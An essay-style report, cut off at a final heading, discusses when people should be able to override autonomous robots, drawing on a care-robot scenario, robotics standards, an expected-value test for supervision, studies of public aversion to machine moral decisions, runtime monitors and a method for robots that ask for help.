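# When human operators should be able to override autonomous robots

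## The principle and the terms it needs

A person overrides a robot by stopping, blocking, restricting or replacing its decision while it is operating. A worwho presses the emergency button on a factory arm overrides it, and so does a remote employee who steers a driverless car out of a blocked street. Roboethics, the branch of applied ethics that deals with the design, manufacture and use of robots, includes the questions of when people should have this power and when they should use it.

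*Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) reports on 21 focus groups, 123 people in all, that discussed four scenarios in France, the Netherlands and the UK. One scenario shows the difficulty. Louis is 75, lives in his own house and falls about once a week. A care robot steadies him when he leaves his chair and usually gets him back on his feet after a fall. Once, he could not get up, lay in the cold for several hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law, who took turns looking after him afterwards, want the robot to alert them as soon as he falls. Louis refuses because he can usually get himself up and does not want them rushing round.

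The scenario has no remote operator, but suppose the robot is linked to one at a call centre, which Draper, Sorell and colleagues mention in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding* as one possible recipient of the alert. The operator can see that Louis has been on the floor for ten minutes. Louis has told the robot not to call anyone, and the robot is following his instruction. The operator has to decide whether to step in.

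The predominant view in every focus group was that the robot should summon help after Louis fell, even against his wishes, though many participants would first give him time to get up. One Dutch carer proposed an alarm after ten minutes in the same spot. Participants agreed on little beyond that and spoke only vaguely of the point at which he would suffer harm without help. Draper and Sorell decline to count these views or generalise from them, so the study is evidence of how people reason about Louis's case and does not measure how many would side with him.

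### The recommendation of 2006

Ten years earlier, the *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) had recommended that operators be able to "limit robots autonomy when the correct robot behaviour is not guaranteed". Gianmarco Veruggio, of the Scuola di Robotica in Genoa, coordinated the document, which came out of a 2006 workshop in that city and drew on more than 50 scientists and technologists. EURON was the European Robotics Research Network. The recommendation appears under "Safety" in the chapter on humanoid robots (section 7.1.5), in a list of matters that working groups on standards committees might study for commercial robots. The list also includes keys to prevent illegal use, a recorder like an aircraft's black box, serial numbers and encryption.

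The reason for this recommendation appears two pages earlier in the chapter. Robots that learn from experience acquire behaviour that nobody programmed, and in some situations their designers cannot predict what they will do. This applies to any robot that learns, whether or not it is humanoid. Veruggio and the other contributors thought that humanoids combined nearly all the problems of other robots, so it seems fair to read the recommendation as general.

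The sentence is only a recommendation, which the contributors defined as advice with neither legal nor moral force. They wrote that their workshop had no standing to draw up a declaration of principles, and they looked only about a decade ahead. They addressed the people who design, make and use robots, and set aside the question of a robot's own ethics. Veruggio's conference paper of the same year, *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, repeats the sentence and these disclaimers.

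The principle would give the operator at the call centre little help. No robot in an ordinary house is guaranteed to behave correctly in every situation, so on a strict reading the condition always holds and the operator may intervene whenever he likes. If "guaranteed" means something looser, such as having passed a safety test, the condition hardly ever holds in normal use. The contributors leaned towards caution, since they endorsed the precautionary principle, which says that people should guard against a threatened harm before science has fully established its causes. They also agreed with one contributor that precaution should not paralyse science and technology. They did not specify a trigger, meaning the evidence or condition that justifies an override or makes the robot ask for one.

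The contributors also did not identify the operator. Louis gives the robot its orders, his daughters-in-law want to reprogram it, and the call centre and the manufacturer might each have access to it. The choice of operator matters for security as well as ethics. The contributors listed ill-intentioned people gaining control of a robot's autonomy among the problems of humanoids, and an intruder can try to use any channel that lets a legitimate operator limit a robot.

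The verb "limit" could mean anything from reducing the robot's speed to cutting its power. The recommendation also does not provide for a wrongful override, in which the operator replaces a right decision by the robot with a worse one. The black box would help investigators discover such a mistake afterwards but would not help the operator avoid it.

### Robots, operators and four kinds of override

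*Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the terminology standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with powered movement and a degree of autonomy, which travels, handles objects or positions them. ISO classes a manipulator that a person steers throughout by remote control as a robotic device rather than a robot.

The same standard defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks on the basis of current state and sensing, "without human intervention". A robot can be autonomous even if somebody could intervene, so the literal wording is unsuitable here. A better definition is the robot's capacity to select and carry out actions without a person's instruction for each one. This capacity comes in degrees. It differs from Louis's autonomy in the ethical sense, which is his capacity to make choices and to lead his life as he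 chooses. The focus groups that defended "autonomy" were defending Louis's autonomy, in this ethical sense.

ISO defines an operator as the person designated to start, monitor and stop the robot's operation. The draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), adds changing parameters and programs, which lets the operator slow a robot down as well as stop it. In this report, the operator is the person authorised to supervise a robot and intervene in what it does, on site or remotely.

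That person can override a robot in four basic ways.

| Form | What the operator does | With Louis's robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | Halts the robot | Halts it while it is helping him up |
| Veto | Blocks one proposed action and leaves the robot running | Forbids it to lift him, in case he has broken a hip |
| Restriction | Narrows what the robot may do, for example its speed, area or permitted actions | Allows only slow movements near him |
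| Takeover | Controls the robot directly | Drives it to his side and sends the alert |

Stopping a robot is safe only if it has a safe state close at hand, a condition it can enter and hold without causing harm. A robot that freezes with a man half out of his chair is not in one. Restricting what the robot may do on its own is often gentler. NASA's controllers do this with their space probes, according to David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University interviewed by the science writer Jeremy Hsu for *Science Fiction's Robotics Laws Need Reality Check*. Woods said they delegate more to the robot while the risk is low, and "they restrict the envelope of autonomy" when unusual things happen.

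Comparison with this table shows a gap in the 2006 wording. Read literally, a principle about limiting autonomy does not cover a robot's omissions. A stop, a veto and a restriction each prevent the robot from doing something it would otherwise do, which is what people ordinarily mean by limiting it. None of the three helps Louis, because he is in danger from what the robot is not doing. The operator can prevent the harm only by making the robot act or by making a phone call without involving the robot.

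The operator's power also depends on their role in the robot's decisions. Engineers say that a human is in the loop when a person must approve each action before the robot carries it out. A human on the loop supervises and may intervene, but the robot acts by itself. When nobody has any part in the decision, the human is out of the loop. If the operator at the call centre steps away for five minutes, a robot that needs approval waits, while a supervised robot carries on.

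A supervisor is useful only to the extent that he is likely to act within the time budget, which is the time between the first sign of a problem and the last moment when an intervention can still prevent the harm. Louis leaves the operator minutes, perhaps an hour. A car heading for a pedestrian may leave a second or two, so a person who nominally supervises it may in fact be out of the loop.

### A broken robot and a disputed one

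The word "correct" in the recommendation covers two distinct cases. A robot may malfunction, as when a faulty sensor shows Louis in his chair while he is lying on the carpet. Or it may work as its designers and users intended, but in a situation where people disagree about what is right.

People easily confuse a robot that has failed with one that is following its user's choice. In a French group of professional carers, one participant complained that the robot "didn't do anything" on the day Louis could not get up, and that it should have raised the alarm. Someone might say the same of a broken smoke detector, but this robot was working, and it called nobody because Louis had chosen not to have it call.

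Each case needs different evidence. To establish a malfunction, an engineer compares what the robot did with what its makers built it to do, and logs, tests or a second sensor will often settle the question. Inspecting the robot won't show whether a clear-headed man may choose to lie on his own floor. Nor will it settle two cases in a Robohub reader poll, *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink*. In one, a woman named Emma orders her care robot to fetch an alcoholic drink. In the other, Jack, who is severely obese and has had a stroke, orders junk food against his doctor's advice. Both robots can do the errand. According to the poll's headline, the answer for the drink depends on who owns the robot, which is a matter of entitlement and has no bearing on whether the robot works.

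In a disputed case, overriding the robot also means overriding a person. Making the robot send the alert overrides Louis's decision, which the robot was only carrying out. Technical skill gives the operator no special authority to do that. Some of Draper and Sorell's participants looked for that authority in an agreement the user made with the robot's providers before the robot entered the house, which the providers could later hold the user to.

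An ethical dilemma, in the strict sense, is a situation in which every available action breaks a serious moral requirement. Louis's fall would probably be one if the only options were to call at once or never to call, because the operator would have to overrule a competent adult or abandon an injured one. But the focus groups would let Louis set the delay, within narrow limits, and choose who receives the alert, though they would not let him switch the alert off altogether. He loses something under that arrangement and may well resent it, but a case with a tolerable middle course is a hard choice, not a dilemma. Many other cases called dilemmas are probably hard choices too.

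Learning makes it harder to distinguish a broken robot from one whose behavior is disputed. If Louis dismissed so many alarms that the robot learned to ignore his falls, it would stop reporting them to anyone, even though no part of it was faulty. It would have adapted to its user, as its designers intended, but nobody, including Louis, would have decided that it should keep quiet when he is unconscious. This is the unpredictability that worried Veruggio and his contributors. Their recommendation gives the operator good grounds to intervene before anyone has settled which kind of failure it is.

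### Obedience or responsibility

The best-known answer to the question of who commands a robot is a fictional one. In the story "Runaround" (1942), Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws. The Second Law requires a robot to obey orders from human beings unless they conflict with the First, which forbids it to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. (The Third tells it to protect itself where the other two permit.)

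Asimov's First Law also covers omissions. If Louis is in danger, it overrides his order and the robot must call for help without any operator being involved. But this depends on the robot's own judgement of danger, which is in doubt when a robot malfunctions. If Louis is not in danger, the Second Law requires the robot to obey human beings but does not say whether Louis, who forbids the call, should take priority over his daughter-in-law, who demands it, or even over a burglar who wants the robot to stay silent.

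In *Beyond Asimov*, Robin Murphy, a specialist in rescue robots, and Woods, the engineer who praised NASA's practice, offered a replacement for Asimov's First Law (Murphy and Woods, 2009). They had two main complaints about the law. The first was that robots could not reliably recognise people or make sense of a scene, an objection that weakens as the machines improve. The second, which does not depend on the state of the technology, was that Asimov makes the robot itself responsible for safety, whereas in law a robot is a product. After an accident, people look for whoever set it up wrongly or failed to stop it. That would change only if legislators gave robots a status like a person's.

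Murphy and Woods's own first law therefore binds humans, who may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and machine meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people "as appropriate for their roles". It might ignore a hacker completely, and it might ask someone who exceeds his authority to have a superior confirm the request. This repairs the fault in Asimov's law of obedience, but somebody has to define the roles of Louis, his family and the call centre before the robot arrives, and Murphy and Woods do not say whose instructions should prevail.

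Murphy and Woods's third law gives the robot enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it allows a smooth transfer of control to others. They had seen how badly transfers can go. A remote operator works through a poor interface with a time delay, may be tired or overloaded, and may fail to respond in time when something abnormal happens. They also complained that designers did not yet treat "return to home if signal lost" as standard equipment. This is an example of a fallback, an action the robot takes by itself when no person responds in time.

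Murphy and Woods do not conclude from this that a person should always be able to take control. They accept that where reaction times are very short, a pilot may have no power to override envelope protection, the software that keeps some aircraft within the limits of safe flight. The 2006 recommendation has no such exception. It deals only with doubts about the robot, while the designers of envelope protection also had doubts about the pilot.

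## Deciding whether a person should have the last word

The designers of envelope protection gave the automation the last word over the pilot. People who work on human-centred automation, in which humans and machines cooperate, usually give it to the human. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, quote the field's usual claim that "the human must have final authority over the automation" and reply that whether this is correct depends on the context. That seems right, but it helps engineers only if they know which features of the context matter.

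### Reasons to give a person the last word

Designers choose a robot's rules, or its training, before they know exactly where it will work. An operator sees the actual situation and may notice a morally relevant fact that no designer thought of. Suppose Louis's robot is designed to wait ten minutes after a fall before it raises the alarm, and he falls with his sleeve a few inches from a gas fire. Anyone looking through the camera would call for help at once, but the robot would wait because its designers didn't account for gas fires.

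Designers of industrial plants long relied on this argument. They automated the routine work and left the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, which the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) calls the "classic" approach in *Ironies of Automation*. She argues that automation may expand the problems with the human operator instead of eliminating them. An operator who no longer does the routine work handles only the cases the designers couldn't automate, and has little practice in handling them. The argument also assumes that the operator can see something the robot can't. If the call centre receives only the robot's report that all is well, the operator won't know about the sleeve or the fire.

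Another reason for an override is that somebody ought to be able to answer for the outcome, and an operator who could have vetoed the action is at least a candidate. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, asks who, if anyone, is morally responsible when an autonomous system directly causes a harm that nobody foresaw. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected to autonomous weapons because there might be nobody it would be fair to hold responsible for what they did.

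Philosophers commonly hold that people are responsible for a system and its consequences only if they have control over them. An operator with two seconds to act and a blurred picture has little more control than a passenger. Giving the operator an override button makes them responsible only if they had a real chance of preventing the harm. Someone can also be accountable for the robot without an override. Murphy and Woods would hold the people who deployed it accountable, whether or not anyone was watching when it went wrong.

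The third argument is that people have a claim to make the decisions that affect them most. The philosopher Jason Millar developed it in 2015 using the idea of a moral proxy, someone who decides on another person's behalf, as a relative does for an unconscious patient. An ideal proxy conveys what the patient would want rather than making his own decision. Millar argued that devices can also act as proxies, and that designers often choose whom a device acts for without realizing it.

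His example is Jane, a fictional patient whose story he adapted from first-person accounts. She has an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD), a small device that monitors her heart and gives it a shock when the rhythm becomes dangerous. Three years after the operation, she felt lightheaded in a meeting at work, and the device delivered seven series of shocks. The first felt like a horse kicking her in the chest. Her doctors told her that the device had performed perfectly and had saved her life.

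An ICD attempts resuscitation only when it is active, so whoever chooses the setting answers a moral question. Jane can't turn hers off, so near the end of her life she would have to persuade someone else to do it. Millar calls such an arrangement paternalistic. He concludes that engineers have an ethical duty to provide a switch, and that users should make an explicit, informed choice about morally important settings.

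Some patients have had to persuade clinicians to remove or deactivate their implanted devices. Pullman and Hodgkinson's *The Curious Case of the De-ICD* describes a man who asked to have his device taken out although it had saved his life at least twice. His advisers warned him that without it he would almost certainly suffer a potentially lethal cardiac event within two years. He was competent to decide, yet the ethics consultation lasted more than eight months. *Who Controls the Medical Technology Placed in Our Bodies?* (2025) presents a hospice case in which a dying patient wanted his device deactivated so that it would not prolong his death, and the consultants supported deactivation. Clinicians can also restrict an ICD, in the sense used above, instead of turning it off completely. According to the Catholic Health Association, they can turn off its painful shocks and leave on its pacing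 function, which eases the symptoms of heart failure.

The obvious safety objection to Millar's switch is that a patient might use it by accident, in haste or while confused. Millar agrees that designers must guard against accidents, but doubts that they should guard against a competent person's deliberate choice. He seems to be right about Jane, because her device affects hardly anyone else. But most robots affect several people, so their claims to have the last word conflict. Louis's falls also affect the daughters-in-law who nurse him, and a car affects everyone on the road.

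Millar's argument also implies that Louis, rather than the call centre, should have the last word, so anyone who cites self-determination to support a human override has to specify which person should be able to use it.

### Reasons to withhold it

One argument against giving a person the last word is that people are slower and less consistent than machines. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a study of moral judgment in traffic, includes the common version that driverless vehicles could pursue ethical goals more consistently than human drivers because they react faster and process more data. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, argues that in cars that still have a driver, the assistance system sometimes needs to take authority from the driver on its own initiative because he may misread the situation.

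A person's slow reactions matter less when there is more time to act, and they don't matter at all if the person exercises control in advance by limiting the robot's speed or where it can operate. The consistency of robots also has a drawback, because a thousand cars with the same software will all make the same mistake in the same circumstances, while a thousand drivers make different ones.

People may also intervene from panic, prejudice or malice. A guard who distrusts black teenagers, for example, could take over the patrol robot he supervises and send it after a boy it would have left alone. Millar himself writes that human proxies fail when bias, emotion or bad reasoning stops them from deciding as the patient would, and that a well-designed device might come closer to doing so. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued similarly that armed robots might behave better than soldiers.

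Robots can acquire the same prejudice from their designers or training data, so removing the guard doesn't guarantee that the boy is left in peace. The example is also a stronger argument against takeover than against other forms of override. With only a stop button, the guard could not send the robot after anyone. He could still do harm by stopping it on its way to help someone, but he could do far fewer kinds of harm.

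An intruder might also use the override channel, as the 2006 roadmap warned. Clinicians program ICDs wirelessly, and an attacker could in theory use the same link to disrupt the device. The risk drew wide attention because Dick Cheney had an ICD while he was U.S. vice president. Physicians who examined the risk knew of no patient harmed this way.

Designers can limit the damage from an attack by letting the override channel carry only a stop command. This works for a robot that can quickly reach a safe state, but not for a pacemaker. They could remove the channel altogether, but then nobody could correct a fault from outside. The risk of intrusion is therefore a drawback to weigh against the benefits of an override, and it rarely decides the matter alone.

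The last objection concerns overrides that exist mainly on paper. A company that wants to deploy an unreliable robot can tell the regulator that a person is always watching, even if that person has forty screens and no authority to take a robot out of service. If the regulator would otherwise have refused permission, the override has done harm before anyone uses it. An essay on AIhub describes a related problem, in which hidden workers continually correct the failures of automated systems but lack the authority to fix them. The company could hardly claim to be surprised if its operator missed something, because, as the philosopher Zerilli and his colleagues point out, researchers have known for many years that operators hand responsibility over to machines and fail to notice when the machines fail.

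A defender of overrides can reply that this argument only counts against sham ones. That is fair, but then anyone who relies on a supervisor to make a robot acceptable should have to show how often the supervisor catches the robot's mistakes.

### An expected-value test

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion that helps a designer decide whether a human or an automatic system should detect failures. The designer needs to know how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, the prior probability of a failure, and the gains from right decisions and losses from wrong ones. The designer then chooses whichever has the better expected value, which is the average result weighted by probability.

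An override poses a slightly different choice, because the robot stays and the designer asks whether to add a person. The same reasoning applies if we define six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the robot's decision is wrong.
- *c* is the chance that the person corrects a wrong decision.
- *f* is the chance that the person overturns a right one.
- *L* is the loss from a wrong decision that stands.
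- *M* is the loss from a wrongful override.
- *K* is the cost of supervision per decision.

Without a supervisor, the robot's mistakes cost *p·L* per decision on average. With one, the uncorrected mistakes cost *p·(1 − c)·L*, the wrongful overrides cost *(1 − p)·f·M*, and the supervision itself costs *K*. Subtracting the second total from the first shows that the override pays if

*p·c·L > (1 − p)·f·M + K*.

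The table uses invented figures to compare two robots under the same operator. The operator corrects 60% of wrong decisions and overturns 1% of right ones, so *c* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.01. Both losses are 100, and supervision costs nothing.

| | Less reliable robot | More reliable robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a wrong decision (*p*) | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Gain from corrections, per decision | 1.2 | 0.3 |
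| Cost of wrongful overrides, per decision | 0.98 | 0.995 |
| Net effect of the operator | +0.22 | −0.695 |
| Wrong decisions corrected, per 10,000 | 120 | 30 |
| Right decisions overturned, per 10,000 | 98 | about 100 |

The operator is equally skilled in both columns, but with the better robot he does more harm than good because he has fewer mistakes to correct and slightly more right decisions to wrongly override. More than three quarters of his interventions with that robot are wrongful. Even with the worse robot, his net benefit is small, and a supervision cost of 0.3 per decision would eliminate it.

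Rearranging the inequality shows that the override breaks even when the robot's error rate is *(f·M + K) / (c·L + f·M)*, or about 1.6% with these figures. If a manufacturer gets its robot's error rate below that, it also has to improve the operator's performance or change what the operator may do. At *p* = 0.005, the override would be worth having only if the operator overturned no more than about three in a thousand of the robot's correct decisions, compared with ten now.

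The operator's rate of correction may not hold steady either. Tan and colleagues note that a record of high reliability may make operators complacent, so that they monitor less closely, and that this problem is worse when the automation degrades silently. If *c* fell to 0.3, the tolerable rate of wrongful overrides would halve, to about 1.5 in a thousand.

Even a *c* of 0.6 is hard to reach. A MITRE review of research on failure detection cites Curry and Gai, who in 1976 divided the response to a failure into detecting, identifying and correcting it. If the three steps were independent, an operator who succeeded at each 84% of the time would complete all three only about 59% of the time. Engineers also can't measure the person alone and put the result into the formula. *Systems with Human Monitors* uses signal-detection analysis to treat an automatic alarm and the person who answers it as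 one system. It shows that designers usually choose the setting that is best for the alarm alone, which is not the best setting for the two together.

Some very reliable robots should still have an override. The example assumes equal losses, but for many robots they are far from equal. If a factory arm moves wrongly, it may crush someone, while a needless stop wastes a minute of production. If *L* is 1,000 and *M* is 10, the same operator is worth having unless the arm errs less than about once in 6,000 decisions. This is a good reason to keep emergency buttons on reliable machines, but it doesn't apply to a robot lifting Louis from the floor, since stopping halfway might drop him.

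The example also assumes that every decision is equally likely to be wrong. Suppose instead that the more reliable robot could identify the 5% of its decisions that contain 80% of its errors. Each of those decisions would have an 8% chance of being wrong, and an operator who reviewed only them would gain 4.8 per decision and lose 0.92. An operator who does harm by reviewing every decision may therefore do good by reviewing only the riskiest ones, provided that the robot or someone else can identify them.

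### What the test leaves out

The formula needs an agreed measure of loss. Louis's daughters-in-law might count the hours he spends on the floor and the risk of infection, while Louis might care more about being left alone. There is no obvious way to weigh these against each other. The disagreement affects *p* as well as *L* and *M*, because people who disagree about what is right will also disagree about how often the robot is wrong. Jane's doctors thought her device had performed perfectly, but if she had been dying and wanted no resuscitation, the same shocks would have been a mistake.

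An expected value is also an average, so a small chance of disaster can have the same average loss as a steady run of minor damage, though many people would prefer the minor damage. This is probably one reason Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss other criteria, but changing the criterion would not settle what counts as a loss.

The formula also omits the claim that some decisions belong to people even when this leads to worse outcomes. The man who wanted his ICD removed may have been making a choice that would shorten his life. If the choice was his to make, showing that the device would have decided better does not justify overriding him. Adding a term for the value of deciding for oneself would not capture this claim, because a larger term could always outweigh it. Someone who believes that the decision is his by right denies that a good enough outcome would entitle others to take it.

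This claim is strong when the person who decides also bears the consequences, as Jane does. It doesn't give the guard a right to direct a patrol robot badly, because the boy bears the consequences. When the operator is deciding about other people who agree on what would harm them, the test is a much better guide.

### Whether people accept moral decisions by machines

Psychologists have studied how widely people hold this view. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies, with participants recruited mainly through an online marketplace in the United States and Canada. Most participants read about a decision by either a person or a computer and rated, from 1 to 5, how permissible it was for that decider to make it.

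| Decision | Human decider | Machine decider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 |

The gap remained even when the operation succeeded, so participants were not simply assuming the computer would get worse results. Bigman and Gray found the same with a military strike. Participants objected more to the computer than to the colonel, whether the missile killed the terrorist or four children on their way to school.

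Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion to a perception that machines lack a full mind. Participants rated the computers lower than the people on the ability to think and plan and on the capacity to feel, and these ratings statistically accounted for part or all of the gap. This does not establish that the perceived lack of mind causes the aversion. When Bigman and Gray gave the computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, participants rated it as more able to feel but did not find its decision significantly more permissible.

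Two further results are more directly relevant to who should have the last word. Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the child's surgery. Four chose the computer, 32 the doctor, and 64 the doctor advised by the computer. In another study, participants could choose only the doctor or the computer. When both succeeded 75% of the time, 7% chose the computer, but 72% chose it when its success rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%.

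So most people moved toward the choice an expected-value test would recommend once they saw the two figures side by side. The other 28% kept the doctor, whose failure rate was five times as high. Some of them may think such decisions belong to people, and others may not have believed the figures. Participants who judged only one decider, without a comparison, did not find the 95% computer significantly more acceptable than the 75% one.

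Later studies of driving extend Bigman and Gray's result to new scenarios, though they don't directly replicate it. Dong, You and Li (2025), in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, ran two experiments, with 254 and 269 participants, in which either a pedestrian or the driver might be sacrificed. In both, participants preferred to leave the decision to a human driver. In the experiment reported in *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, participants always judged an action more justified when a human driver took it than when an autonomous vehicle did. However, they applied similar principles to both and favoured actions that spared the most lives.

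People may still distrust a machine that only gives advice, the role 64 of the 100 participants preferred for it. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett report four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants. People expected artificial advisers to be more utilitarian, meaning more likely to judge an action by its total consequences, and they distrusted advisers who reasoned this way.

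This is evidence about what people accept, and people can be wrong about who decides better. It is also only indirect evidence about overrides, because a doctor who takes advice from a computer decides from the start, whereas an operator has to notice that a robot is about to do the wrong thing and step in. Someone might want a doctor to choose the operation but not want a bystander to interrupt a robot performing it.

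The aversion may also depend on whose wishes the machine serves. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* discusses a paper by Laakasuo which suggests that people may accept disobedience in the name of a patient's autonomy more readily from a robot than from a human. The institute is cautious about whether the finding is reliable. If it is, people might more readily forgive Louis's robot than a human carer for refusing his daughters-in-law.

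## Recognising when correct behaviour is not guaranteed

An operator who can't review every decision needs to know which ones to look at. The 2006 recommendation singles out the moments when correct behaviour "is not guaranteed". But engineers can guarantee a robot's behaviour in one sense without guaranteeing it in others.

### Proofs, tests and operating limits

The strictest guarantee is a mathematical proof about the program that makes the robot's decisions. Engineers often obtain one by model checking, in which a computer checks that a given property holds in every state the program can reach in a model of its surroundings. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) built a program that uses an ethical policy to choose between plans. They showed that they could prove it executes the most ethical plan available "to the best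 of its beliefs".

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes an earlier prototype that controls an unmanned aircraft. In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. If it turns left, it may damage itself and the runway lights. If it turns right, it may damage itself and hit a member of staff who has strayed onto the airfield. If it continues straight, it may hit a manned aircraft that is crossing the runway. The policy ranks damage to the unmanned aircraft as least serious, then damage to airport hardware, then a collision with people, then a collision with a manned aircraft. The program compares the worst possible outcome of each route and turns left.

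The proof concerned another scenario, in which an intruder flies straight at the aircraft and may or may not turn away. The model checker explored 54 states for each property, in under 30 seconds. Dennis and colleagues proved that whenever the program chose a plan that risked violating one of its concerns, every plan it had not yet tried risked something at least as bad.

The proof does not check the information that a separate planner gives the program about what each route puts at risk. In the prototype, the researchers wrote this information themselves. If the planner missed the member of staff, the aircraft would turn right, towards him, and the proof would still be valid. Fisher acknowledges this limit in slides for a workshop talk: "we verify not what system does, but what it tries to do".

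The proof also assumes that the ranking is correct. The printed code for the brake failure numbers the four concerns in the opposite direction from the text, which is probably a slip or an unexplained change of convention. A program that applied the text's rule to those numbers would follow its policy perfectly and still drive straight at the manned aircraft.

Tests can cover the whole robot, including the sensors and motors left out of a proof about its decisions. If a robot fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 3,000 lifts without a failure, a manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that the robot fails in fewer than about one lift in 1,000. Showing that a machine is very reliable takes many trials. To show that a factory arm errs less than once in 6,000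 decisions, the manufacturer would need about 18,000 decisions in a row without an error.

The claim holds only for lifts like those in the test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that evidence about one configuration may not apply after someone changes the robot or its task. A robot that learns in use keeps changing, so its test record describes an earlier version. Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure, and more tests won't help them do that in a disputed case such as Louis's.

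A manufacturer can also limit its guarantee of correct behaviour to stated conditions, such as indoor use on a dry, level floor with a user who weighs less than 100 kg. Engineers of driverless cars call such a list the operational design domain. The list shows the operator where the proofs and test results apply, though it does not itself guarantee what the robot will do under those conditions. It also gives the operator a simple test, because the guarantee no longer applies once the robot is outside the listed conditions. However, the manufacturer can list only the conditions that somebody thought of. If nobody thought of gas fires, a robot in a room with one is still within its limits.

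### Monitoring the limits while the robot works

The limits are useful only if something detects when the robot crosses them. A runtime monitor is a small program, separate from the robot's main controller, that compares sensor readings with the limits many times a second. In a Simplex architecture, the monitor can also switch control from the main controller to a simpler one that engineers have been able to verify.

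Suppose a delivery robot travels along a hospital corridor at 2 metres per second. Its main controller is a neural network that steers smoothly around people, but nobody can prove much about it. The backup controller can only brake in a straight line, at 1 metre per second squared, but engineers can prove that it stops the robot within 2 metres. The monitor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle every tenth of a second, and switching controllers takes another two tenths. In the worst case, the robot travels 0.2 metres before the next measurement and 0.4 metres during the switch, so the monitor has to start the switch once the obstacle is within 2.6 metres.

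The engineers can now make a guarantee about the robot that holds however badly the neural network behaves, and they don't need to understand the network to make it. But the guarantee depends on the assumptions in the calculation. Switching at 2.6 metres is enough for a trolley left in the corridor. If a nurse is walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, she covers about 3.5 metres before it stops, so the monitor has to switch at about 6 metres. With that setting, the robot would hardly move in a busy ward.

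The monitor may also fail at the same time as the controller it checks. If both rely on one camera, a smear on the lens can blind them both. The backup controller also needs a safe state it can reach quickly. If Louis is half out of his chair, it would have to lower him gently, which depends on what he does and is much harder to verify than braking.

A monitor can also prompt the operator to intervene by sending an alert when it switches. But it can do this only for conditions the robot measures, and some doubts are about what a person meant.

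### A robot that asks when it is unsure

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask a person what to do. The paper gives the example of a kitchen robot that is told to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, a plastic one and a metal one that could start a fire.

The robot plans with a large language model, a program trained on text to predict the next word. The model proposes up to four next steps, KnowNo adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. These probabilities are unreliable because language models are often confident and wrong. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases with known answers to decide how many options the robot has to consider.

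With small numbers, a single decision goes like this:

1. Engineers collect 19 calibration cases and label the right option in each. They give each case a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the model thought the right option unlikely.
2. They choose how often they will tolerate an error, say 10% of the time. They multiply 19 + 1 by 0.9, which gives 18, and take the 18th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.75.
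3. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.75, or 0.25.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose that in a new case the model assigns probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 to three options. Two of them reach the 0.25 threshold, so the robot asks for help. A robot that always took the most likely option would have acted without asking.

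Using the 18th score gives the robot a 90% chance of keeping the right option, provided that the new case and the 19 calibration cases come independently from the same source. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places when the scores are ordered, so it has an 18/20 chance of falling in the first 18. When it does, the model has given the right option a probability of at least 0.25, so the robot keeps it. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate for this to hold, but a poor model leaves more options, so the robot asks more often.

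Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E. The share of right plans still met the 85% target, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. Labelling the 400 calibration cases took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks. For multi-step tasks, they calibrated on whole sequences, scoring each by the lowest probability the model gave the right option at any step.

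In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75%. It completed the task in 74% of trials when it could ask for help, compared with 38% when it never asked. It asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. This was less often than a rival method, but still a lot of interruption given that the robot failed in about a quarter of trials.

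The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, not its execution. In an office kitchen, the robot ended up with the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only about three quarters. Ren and colleagues state that the guarantee on completing a task assumes the robot can carry out its plan and that its text description of the scene is right. It also assumes that the person answers correctly when the robot asks.

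Another limitation is that the 90% is an average. If a tenth of Louis's requests come at night, the robot could misunderstand every one of them and still meet the guarantee, if it understood all the others. The guarantee also stops holding if new cases no longer resemble the old ones, for example because Louis moves house or a stroke changes his speech. The robot might then be confident and wrong much more often than one time in ten.

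### Confidence is the wrong trigger for a dilemma

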